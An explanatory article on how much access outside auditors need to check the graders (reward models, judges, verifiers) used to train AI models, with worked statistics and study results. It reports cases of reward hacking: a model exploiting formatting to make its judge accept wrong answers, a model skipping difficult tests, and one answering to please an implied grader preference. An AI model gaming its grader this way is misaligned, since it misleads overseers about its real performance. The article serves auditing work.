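# What access auditors need to check the graders that train AI models

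## Graders, and the five levels of access to them

An AI language model first learns to predict text. In a later stage of training, called reinforcement learning, it writes answers to many prompts, a system called a grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a neural network, a language model with marking instructions, or an ordinary computer program. Developers also use graders to test finished models. Outside auditors take an interest in graders because a fault in a grader can lead to a fault in the model's behavior. How much an auditor can find out depends on what the developer provides, which may be a few scores, the numbers inside the network, or permission to alter the network and observe the effects.

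### How scores shape a model

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained small language models on medical, legal and financial questions using group relative policy optimisation, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the grader scores each one. The training procedure compares each score with the group's average and spread, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) to favour answers that scored above the average over those that scored below it. Adding the same bonus to every answer therefore has no effect on training, but a small bonus for one style of answer affects training on every prompt where the answers differ in that style.

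The score comes without a reason, so the model may learn something other than what the designers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a well-known case in which a game-playing program was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right. They also describe a language model that, late in its training, answered 4 to a request for a random odd number. The request came with a stray block of text implying that the grader rewarded even numbers.

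However, a more accurate grader does not always produce a better trained model. Plesner and colleagues measured how often each grader agreed with much more expensive reference models, and how well the models trained with it performed. On one set of medical questions, a model trained with the grader GPT oss 20B scored 0.37, while the same model trained with Grok 4.20 scored 0.46, although GPT oss 20B had agreed with the references more closely. Very weak graders could still do harm, and one left the smallest model performing well below its starting level. The study did not establish which errors caused the harm. A plausible guess is that scattered errors partly cancel out over a long training run, while errors that all favour one style push the model in the same direction each time. If so, an auditor can learn rather little from an overall error rate, and the direction of the errors matters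 more.

### Reward models, judges and verifiers

A **reward model** is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers usually make one out of a language model. As Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, the builder removes the final part of the network, which would normally produce probabilities for the next word, and puts a "value head" in its place, which produces the score. Training then uses human choices. People look at two answers to one prompt and pick the better, and a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links their choices to the scores:

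P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If answer a scores 2.0 and answer b scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the reward model predicts that people would pick a in about 82 out of 100 comparisons. During training, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the answer people picked. That is about 0.20 if they picked a and about 1.70 if they picked b.

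The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both would leave every prediction unchanged. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, and an auditor has to compare scores, preferably for answers to the same prompt.

Internally, a reward model is much like any language model. It has weights, and it has activations, the numbers its inner layers compute while it processes an answer. It doesn't output probabilities for the next word, because the builder removed the part that produced them.

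A **judge** is a language model prompted to grade answers. The prompt often includes a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. In Plesner and colleagues' set-up for medical questions, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weights for the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. For example, a rubric might give 5 points for the right dose of a drug, 3 for advice to check with a pharmacist, and −4 for presenting a guess as fact. An answer that gives the right dose but presents a guess as fact would receive a reward of (5 − 4) / 8, or 0.125. If the judge overlooked the guess, the same answer would receive 0.625.

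A judge consists of instructions and a language model that processes them, and the developer may not own that model. Plesner and colleagues selected judges including Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are commercial models that run on their makers' servers. A developer that rents such a model can show an auditor the judge's instructions and all its verdicts, but it doesn't have the model's activations.

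A **verifier** is a program that checks an answer by fixed rules. It might compare the last line of a calculation with the known result or run tests on a piece of code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends using a verifier wherever the task allows, because a program gives the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation whose gaps the model being trained can find. Verifiers can have gaps too. Højmark and colleagues mention a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. A verifier consists of source code and has no activations, so an auditor who can read the code, see the test cases and run the program has full access to it.

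Papers don't use these names consistently. Plesner and colleagues call their rubric-marking language models "verifiers". *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) discusses generative reward models, which write out a critique and so do have word probabilities. One training run may also combine several graders. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a run that used separate rewards for mathematics and for general questions. The trained model found a layout of headers, bullets and bold type that led the judge to mark wrong answers as correct. An auditor would want to know early on which grader scored which answers and what each grader outputs.

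### The five levels

For a grader that is a neural network, access comes in five levels. Each normally includes the ones above it in the table.

| Level | What the auditor receives | What the auditor may do | Usual term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | The number or verdict for each answer submitted | Choose the answers and compare the results | Black-box |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each possible next word or word piece, where the grader is a language model that writes its verdict | See how close the verdict was to going the other way | Grey-box |
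| Activations | The numbers in the grader's inner layers as it processes an answer | Look for what the grader registers, for instance with a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off the activations | Grey-box or white-box |
| Gradients | How much the score changes for a small change in each input, activation or weight | Search for the changes that move the score most | White-box |
| Interventions | The score after a change inside the network | Alter activations or weights, or train the grader further, and score the answers again | White-box |

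The amount of access can vary even within a single level. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) uses a similar scale but adds access to the inner layers one at a time, starting from the output, so a promise of "activations" might cover one layer or all of them.

The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box are older and coarser than the five levels. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), black-box access lets an auditor submit inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access covers everything inside, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to train the model further. Outside-the-box access means information about how the developer built and used the system, such as code, data, documentation and internal test results. It is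 separate from the five levels, because an auditor could hold every weight of a reward model and still not know which human choices went into it, or whether it was the one the developer actually used.

Other papers define the levels differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts some further training on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for logs and prompts from a system in use, with no internals, and puts training data under white-box. An offer of "grey-box access to the grader" could therefore mean its activations or just a file of old verdicts, so it is safer for an agreement to name what the auditor will get.

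The levels are not strictly cumulative either. A developer can run a computation on its own servers and return only the result, such as the gradient of a score with respect to each word of an answer, without sharing the weights or activations. Interfaces that let customers train a hosted model further already allow a kind of intervention without showing them the weights. Access to the full weights provides all five levels, but none of them strictly requires handing the weights over. Some levels don't apply to some graders. An ordinary reward model has no token probabilities, and none of the levels from activations onwards apply to a verifier.

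### Why graders are a special case

According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), external researchers often rely on queries to deployed systems, while a company's own teams may see the internals and the training pipeline. A training grader is part of that pipeline. Developers give the public the model's answers but have little reason to release the scores that shaped them, so an outsider usually starts without even the access in the top row of the table.

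Proposals for auditor access tend to focus on the trained model. Charnock and colleagues' list of access methods includes versions saved during training, versions without safety training, and the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. It does not include reward models or judges.

The released model gives some indirect evidence about the grader. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a reward model, used more words of certainty than words of doubt, while models without that stage showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that the training stage is responsible, but not necessarily the grader, since the prompts or other details of the training could also play a part.

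Most direct evidence about reward models comes from ones that anyone can download. *Reward Auditor* (2025) covers 26 popular reward models, including several from the Skywork and InternLM2 series. Without access, outsiders cannot determine whether the leading developers' internal graders share the faults of these public ones. Judges are a partial exception, because if the language model behind a judge is publicly available, an auditor who obtains the instructions and settings can rebuild the judge and produce scores without further help.

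### An example: the reward model and the confident tone

Suppose a developer releases an assistant for general questions, and users complain that it states wrong answers confidently. The developer trained it with a reward model, built from a language model and human choices as described above, and says the reward model favours correct answers. An auditor suspects that it favours a confident tone. To test this, the auditor writes four answers to the question of when the Suez Canal opened. The canal opened in 1869, and digging began in 1859. The case and its scores are invented.

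| | Plain: "It opened in …" | Hedged: "I may be wrong, but I think it opened in …" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (1869) | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong (1859) | 2.0 | −0.5 |

The reward model here gives 1.0 point for being right and 2.5 for sounding sure. The confident wrong answer therefore scores 1.5 points more than the hedged correct one, so by the Bradley–Terry formula the model predicts that people would choose the wrong answer 82% of the time.

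Real reward models show the same tendency. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one then at the top of a leading benchmark. They held that a plain correct answer should score highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one. All five models scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, and their accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average when that answer contained a hedge.

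It is less clear whether such models reward confidence or penalize doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports an average score of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with added words of certainty, and −1.86 for hedged ones, which looks more like a penalty for doubt than a bonus for confidence. But in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), reward models gave the same response a higher score when it came with a higher stated confidence. How an answer expresses confidence seems to affect its score, so an auditor would need to test more than one form.

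The invented scores have other possible explanations. The hedged answers are longer, and Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models give lower scores to long answers. The reward model may also be unable to distinguish 1869 from 1859 reliably, and may use tone as a clue because confident-sounding answers were more often right in the human choices it was trained on. The developer would have to repair that fault differently from one where the model rewards confidence regardless of the facts.

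## How to tell which level a question needs

One way to decide how much access a question needs is to ask whether two graders could look identical at a given level of access and still have different true answers to the question. If they could, that level is too low; otherwise it is enough. This test comes from reasoning rather than an established standard, but an auditor can apply it quickly by starting with scores and moving up only when a level fails.

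In the Suez Canal example, the auditor asked whether the reward model scores a confident wrong answer higher than a hedged correct one. Scores are enough to answer this, because two reward models that give every answer the same score can't differ on it. Suppose another reward model gives the plain answer the same score whether the date is 1859 or 1869. It may be unable to distinguish the two dates, or its inner layers may distinguish them while its final layers ignore the difference. The auditor would need activations to find out which, because two reward models could agree on every score and differ on this point. Two reward models could also match at every level and still differ in whose choices went into their training, so that question needs training records.

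Two systems can behave identically but work differently. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes two small networks, one with feedback loops and the other a simple chain. Their outputs depend on their inputs in exactly the same way, so no number of outputs could tell them apart. Recording a single unit inside the network gave odds of 20 to 1 for the right description after about 17 trials.

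### Four reasons to look inside

A grader's behaviour is the score it gives to every possible answer to every possible prompt. If its verdicts vary from run to run, as a judge's can, its behaviour is how often it gives each verdict. Someone with unlimited queries could write all of this down, so unlimited scores would settle every question about behaviour. That leaves four reasons for an auditor to want the internals:

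- The failure is too rare to sample. Unlimited queries would reveal it, but real auditors have a budget.
- The question is about causes inside the network, such as whether a reward model registers a factual error and lets the tone outweigh it.
- The question is about a modified grader. Two reward models may give the same scores today and very different ones after the same further training, for instance if one has lost its preference for confident answers and the other merely has a correction on top of it.
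- The evidence may be false. A developer could submit scores from a cleaner grader than the one it used in training.

Auditors can answer some questions about causes without access to the grader's internals. For example, they can test whether length or tone lowers the score of a hedged answer by having the grader score long confident answers and short hedged ones. Access to internals also gives limited protection against false evidence, because a developer could fake activations too, though with more effort. Attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which code and model it ran, addresses this problem more directly.

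The auditor must also judge whether the imagined pair is realistic. An auditor can always imagine a grader that behaves well on every query tried so far and badly on the next. If imagining one were enough, full access would be justified for every question, so the test is only useful if the auditor can say how training might have produced such a grader.

### Rare faults and random queries

Suppose a fault affects a share p of inputs, and the auditor draws inputs at random. One query misses the fault with probability 1 − p, and n independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, that second probability has to fall to 0.05:

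(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3.0 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

| Share of inputs with the fault | Random queries for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

If 30,000 random queries don't reveal the fault, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that it affects fewer than 1 input in 10,000.

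Three million queries to a small reward model may be affordable. Recognising the one faulty score is harder, since the other 2,999,999 may look much the same. A program can check scores where a fixed rule gives the right answer, but a person has to check them on questions of taste or tone.

Rare faults in a grader also matter more than their frequency suggests. A training run that scores ten million answers would trigger a one-in-a-million fault about ten times. If the fault gives an answer a higher score than it deserves, training then makes similar answers more likely, and the fault may not stay rare. The model that learned to use headers and bold type to make its judge accept wrong answers presumably used them that way only occasionally at first. A random sample of answers from before such a run would understate the problem.

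### Searching for the fault

The 3/p figure assumes that the auditor draws inputs at random. Suppose one answer in a million triggers a fault, but one in a thousand does among answers with an invented citation. An auditor who suspects invented citations and tests only those answers needs about 3,000 queries instead of three million.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested a systematic version of this idea called importance sampling. The method draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more likely, then weights each hit to correct for the change. If the method made an input 1,000 times more likely than usual, a hit on that input counts as a thousandth of a hit. They used three small language models and chose outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, established beforehand with about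 4.3 billion random samples per case. Each method was then limited to 65,536 model calls, too few for random sampling to find most of these outputs even once. Importance sampling gave the best estimates.

Both search methods used gradients to choose which words to try, but an auditor can also target a search with scores alone, by following a hunch or by making small changes to an answer and keeping the ones that raise the score. This works fairly well on a reward model, because its score can show that an answer is getting closer to the fault, while a pass-or-fail verdict would not. So an auditor looking for a rare fault has reason to ask for gradients when searching by scores would take too many tries or keeps getting stuck.

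A search that finds no examples will usually estimate the probability as zero, which could be badly wrong. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried methods that don't need an example. One records activations from ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs. The 65,536 records give about 4.3 billion combinations, and the method counts how many would produce the rare output. It did better than random sampling but worse than importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this method tends to overestimate rare events, because it treats the two parts as independent when they may not be. Their own method works through a series of less rare steps, much as a one-in-a-million event can be six one-in-ten events in a row. Which method did better depended on whether they penalised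 underestimates more heavily than overestimates. The models were again very small, with one to four layers, so it is unclear how well any of these methods would work on a large reward model.

Forecasting from ordinary tests takes fewer resources, but it assumes that later queries resemble earlier ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolated from a test set to deployments up to a thousand times larger. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used risk estimates for 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to reliably predict the worst case among the other 70%. Training against a grader breaks the assumption behind both forecasts because it changes the answers the grader receives.

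### The argument that black-box audits are insufficient

Casper and colleagues make the best-known case for deeper access. They first point out that there are far too many possible inputs to test. Auditors have to guess which inputs are relevant, and tests based on these guesses have missed jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). The results also depend on who wrote the queries. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Queries also reveal little about what causes a model's behaviour, and a language model's explanation of its own decision often doesn't match how it reached the decision.

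Casper and colleagues argue that, without further assumptions, a finite number of queries can show that a black-box system has a failure but can't guarantee that it has none. For evidence that a failure is absent, they look at the system's internals. For example, an auditor might worry that a model tells conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear. If no classifier could predict the user's politics from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence against the worry than any number of conversations in which nothing went wrong.

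They add that gradients make the search for failures much more efficient, and that many black-box attacks are indirect versions of gradient attacks. Some estimate the gradient from many queries, and others are developed on an open model and then tried on the closed one. Permission to train the model further would let auditors look for abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed.

These arguments cover all four reasons for looking inside, but some of the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. Much of the evidence on gradient attacks comes from image classifiers, where an attacker can adjust pixels smoothly. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that attacks are harder to optimise for text, and that black-box methods, including prompts written by people, are competitive for attacking language models. They also describe thoroughly understanding a large network's internals as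 an unsolved problem, so white-box access doesn't yet provide the guarantees that queries can't give.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, noted that Casper and colleagues had not set out a concrete method, and supplied one. They altered the activations that represent concepts such as gender and watched how the model's decisions changed in four simulated settings, including credit scoring and college admissions. The decisions depended substantially on these concepts, even where standard black-box tests showed little or no bias. However, a different black-box test confirmed the finding, so the bias could be detected from the model's behaviour, and the standard tests had used the wrong inputs. By the two-grader test, this question needed only scores, although the internal method helped to show that better inputs were worth looking for.

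### Measuring what access adds

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured how an auditor's success depends on access, data and computing power, varying all three together. They pointed out that debates about access tend to ignore the other two. In each experiment the auditor was a probe, here a small neural network trained to carry out the audit. Access meant how far back from the output the probe could read the target model. Data meant the number of queries or transcripts, and compute meant the number of parameters in the probe. They ran every combination 64 times, with eight random draws of the models or data and eight random starts for the probe. For the second and third tasks they measured success by AUROC, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1.0 for one that separates two classes perfectly.

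| Audit task | More access | More data | More compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Detect swapped responses | AUROC starts at 0.50, then gains 0.08 from the raw score, 0.06 from the last hidden layer, almost nothing from the middle one and 0.05 from the first | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps beyond the smallest probes |
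| Detect lies | AUROC gains 0.13 from one hidden layer, then 0.01 or less from each further layer | AUROC gains 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | AUROC gains at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

For the first task they trained 1,650 small classifiers. The probe had to estimate each classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups, from 4 to 100 queries. Two classifiers with the same outputs must have the same gap, so outputs are enough by the two-grader test. The experiment supports this, since access beyond outputs helped a little, but the main limit was the number of queries behind each average.

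In the second task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues chose a substitute input that was close to the real one and for which the model gave the opposite prediction with similar confidence. The probe did no better than chance from predictions alone, regardless of the amount of data or compute. This is a pure case of false evidence, because an honest developer with another model could have returned the same predictions. Each useful layer made the mismatch easier to spot, but the gains in the table add up to an average AUROC of only about 0.69, which is well short of reliable detection.

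The third task used four open language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. The probe was given a question and the model's reply, and had to classify the reply as a lie or not. Access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts gave an AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Results varied a good deal between models. From the text alone, the AUROC was 0.91 for Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral. Full access raised it by 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral, so a rule about access based on Gemma would have been wrong for Mistral.

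These probes were trained on examples from models prompted to lie. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on new examples of the same kind and 0.67 on other kinds of lie, such as denying knowledge to a user who states a harmful purpose. More data often made the score on other kinds slightly worse, and for one kind of lie so did access to hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes fit too closely to the kind of lie they were trained on. An auditor who tested such a probe only on that kind would have far too much confidence in it.

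The experiments therefore support Casper and colleagues on false evidence and, with a large caveat, on lies. More access was not worthwhile for the fairness gap. But the study didn't test the strongest part of Casper and colleagues' argument, because its access stopped at activations. No probe used gradients, changed a weight or searched for a worst case. The results also depend on the kinds of probe Goyal and colleagues tried, and a better method might get more out of the same access. They cite an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not.

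### Audits by queries alone

Some of the best evidence that access to predictions alone can be enough comes from small medical models. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks on simulated patients to predict death after a bleed around the brain, and planted a known relationship in most of them. The auditor, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, had a calculator that gave it either a network's weights or only its predictions. It recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs that had one, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and was as accurate with predictions alone as with weights. Another network was trained on labels that under-recorded deaths among women farmers over 65. The language model found this group in all six runs, three with each kind of access. An ordinary search script with only predictions also found the group, in under a second, but put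 the age boundary at 70.

A second study that month, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), moved to real data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. Liu and Yang trained eight models and made 24 flawed copies with one planted error each. The language model, which could only submit queries, found the error in 69 of 72 runs. A script written for the purpose found all 24. The language model also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 that a program could check failed the check. Most of the ones that failed were real features of the models but very small. The language model listed more problems for the clean models (17 per run on average) than for the flawed ones (10), so a long list of findings did not indicate a flawed model.

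The prompt described the three kinds of problem to look for, and the planted errors were large and common. The smallest group with falsely low predictions held about 6% of patients, so by the 3/p rule, about 50 random queries would probably include a patient from that group.

*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) tested whether the language model Claude Opus 5.5 could find faults in networks that decided whether a request for a radiotherapy plan could go to automated planning or needed a physicist. Some networks had learned to ignore a whole rule or had a threshold in the wrong place, and Opus 5.5 found all 15 of these faults from the weights. It also found all five of those it tried with no weights and at most 150 queries. Three other networks had a much narrower fault, a hidden trigger that tended to make them send requests with a missing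 structure to automated planning if the target volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Opus 5.5 found one of the three triggers from the weights and a different one by queries.

The published input ranges imply that the trigger covered at most one in 400 of the randomly drawn test requests. Random sampling would need about 1,200 queries to have a 95% chance of hitting it, so 150 was a small budget. Access to the weights did not solve the problem either. Nusrat and Nusrat note that hidden triggers can be built that no efficient inspection of the weights can reveal. Reading weights also worked poorly for clearing healthy networks, as Opus 5.5 cleared only two of five without being told to give a final answer. The best detector was a simple program that compared each network's decisions with the written rules on about 400,000 requests. It separated every flawed network from every healthy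 one in under a second.

### From these models to graders

None of these studies audited a grader. The stroke models take 25 inputs, mostly yes-or-no facts about a patient, and a program can explore much of that space. A reward model takes a whole conversation, so success with queries alone on the stroke models is weak evidence that queries would find an unexpected fault in a reward model. The exhaustive check against written rules also works for verifiers if someone can state exactly what the verifier should accept. Nobody can usually do this for a reward model trained on human preferences.

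The fairness result probably carries over best. A bonus for confident tone is a difference between two averages, just as a fairness gap is, so an auditor measuring it should ask for more queries before asking for activations. If the bonus varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 2 points, 100 matched pairs of answers would let the auditor estimate the average bonus to within about 0.4 points, and 10,000 pairs to within about 0.04. Access to activations would add little to that precision.

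Swapped responses correspond to a developer that lets the auditor query a different reward model from the one used in training. The auditor could not detect this from scores alone if the substitute is plausible. Activations might help, but the probes in the experiment were trained on about 1,050 other classifiers for which the researchers knew the right answer. An auditor of a single proprietary reward model would have no such collection, and may do better to ask for proof of which model is running.

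An auditor might train a probe on wrong dates to find out whether a reward model registers factual errors. The drop from 0.99 to 0.67 in the lie-detection result suggests that such a probe could fail on wrong doses or invented citations, so the auditor should test it on several kinds of error that were not in its training data before relying on its results.

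## What scores alone can answer

An auditor who sees only the grader's scores can compare them with people's judgements, see whether the score changes when they repeat a query or change one feature of an answer, and check how good the highest-scoring answers really are. Most of these tests also need something from outside the grader, such as labels that the auditor trusts.

### Scores from different prompts

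Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, the zero point can vary from prompt to prompt. Write r(x, a) for the score of answer a to prompt x, and add an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt. The probability that people prefer a to b becomes

σ([r(x, a) + c(x)] − [r(x, b) + c(x)]) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

which is the same as before. People's choices between two answers to one prompt therefore say nothing about what c(x) should be, and the reward model can end up with any value.

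A reward model might give 4.0 to an answer about tax and −2.0 to one about baking, even if the first is the worst of ten tax answers and the second is the best baking answer. An auditor who averaged scores by subject and found a bias against baking might have measured only c(x), the part of the score that depends on the prompt alone.

Comparing answers to the same prompt avoids this. For prompts that contain a user's misconception, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) takes 64 answers that agree with the user and 64 that correct the mistake. It subtracts each prompt's average score from its answers' scores, then counts the prompts where the agreeing answers score higher.

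Doubling every score keeps the rankings the same, but it makes the predicted preferences more certain and can lead training to pull the model further from where it started. An effect of "2 points" therefore needs to be compared with something, such as the usual gap between the same reward model's scores for right and wrong answers.

### Agreement with trusted labels

The most common audit counts how often the grader picks the answer already known to be better. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,865 prompts in six areas. Most prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. The best reward model in the paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers but 66.3% at checking precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, had a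 lower average of 79.5% but scored 89.8% in mathematics, compared with 77.6% for the Skywork model. An auditor should therefore ask for results in the areas where the developer used the grader.

Small test sets also make these figures uncertain. Only 160 prompts cover precise instructions, so the 66.3% has a standard error of √(0.663 × 0.337 / 160), or about 3.7 percentage points.

Two raters can agree by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

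κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, used kappa on 21 judges in March and April 2026, so the newest models are missing. Their test sets included MT-Bench, which records which answers experts preferred, and JudgeBench, which has answers that are objectively right or wrong. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured position bias as how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%.

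| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.836 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.825 | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.810 | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.192 |

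These judges have nearly equal raw agreement scores, but their JudgeBench scores vary widely. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

Chance agreement alone can't explain the drop from raw agreement to kappa, though Norman and colleagues attribute the drop to it. If two verdicts were equally common, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70, not 0.51. Some of the drop probably comes from pairs that people called a tie, which the raw figure excludes and kappa apparently includes.

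A high benchmark score, like the agreement rates in Plesner and colleagues' study, doesn't guarantee a good training result. Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark scores correlated well with results from best-of-n selection, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The correlation was weaker for reinforcement learning, where results could fall sharply if the reward model and the trained model came from different model families. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, compared its ranking of reward models with their rankings in use. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Two other benchmarks of personal preference had correlations of 0.14 or below.

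### Paired edits

To find out what a grader rewards, an auditor can take an answer, change one feature, and score both versions. For pair i the difference is

d_i = r(x_i, edited answer) − r(x_i, original answer)

The average of these differences estimates the effect of the edit. Its standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs.

Suppose the auditor in the Suez Canal example tries eight questions, each with a plain and a hedged version of a wrong answer. The first row repeats the earlier scores, and all the numbers are invented.

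| Question | Plain | Hedged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Suez Canal) | 2.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | −3.0 | −4.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | −7.5 | −8.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | −3.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 5.0 | −0.5 |
| 7 | −1.0 | −4.0 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Average | 0.75 | −1.25 | 2.0 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 1.56, so the standard error is 1.56/√8, or 0.55. With only eight pairs, a 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors each way, from about 0.7 to 3.3. The plain version probably scores higher, but the size of the bonus is very uncertain.

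Pairing matters here because the scores vary so much between questions. If the auditor treated the two columns as unrelated samples, the standard error would be 2.2, and a difference of 2.0 could easily be due to chance. Subtracting within each pair removes c(x) and anything else the two versions share.

Auditors can also use the pilot to estimate how many pairs a full test needs. A 95% margin of error of m points requires about (1.96 × s / m)² pairs, or about 235 for a margin of 0.2 points. An 80% chance of detecting a true effect of δ points requires about (2.8 × s / δ)² pairs, or roughly 210 for an effect of 0.3 points.

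It is hard to change only one feature of a text. Auditors usually have a language model do the rewriting, and it tends to tidy up other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this using film reviews. The researchers added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite them to begin with a consonant. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. GPT-4o had also fixed the typos, so the higher score may not mean that the reward model penalizes opening vowels.

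They solved this by rewriting the text a second time to restore the original feature, then comparing the two rewrites. The second rewrite began with a vowel again, had no typos, and scored −5.6, so the apparent effect vanished. On real reward models, this method found much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers did, so some reported length bias may come from the test data. The correction relies on the rewriter making the same accidental changes in both directions, which is plausible for typos but less so for edits that naturally add or remove text.

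An effect is also not necessarily a fault, since people may like the feature too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the double rewrite to test length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each and three human votes per pair. They reported two measures:

- **Skew** is the share of pairs where the grader prefers the edited version.
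- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs where the grader disagrees with the human majority.

The graders chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but people mostly chose it too, since the reward models' choices differed from theirs in only about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time. The three judges tested chose the flattering version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. With 100 pairs, each share has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, so these results can establish the large gaps but can't rank graders with similar scores.

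An auditor can edit the prompt instead of the answer. Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to questions that each reward model could already answer correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, the five reward models favored the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The restriction to those questions matters because a reward model that can't answer a question correctly might reasonably defer to the user. To test for group bias, the auditor can change only the name of the group. Little else can go wrong with this edit, provided the right answer doesn't depend on the group.

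### Order and repetition

A judge that compares two answers may favor one because of the order in which they appear, so the auditor should show it every pair in both orders. Norman and colleagues found position bias ranging from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.125. The gap between the two Gemini models suggests that auditors shouldn't assume a judge is sound because another model from the same maker is.

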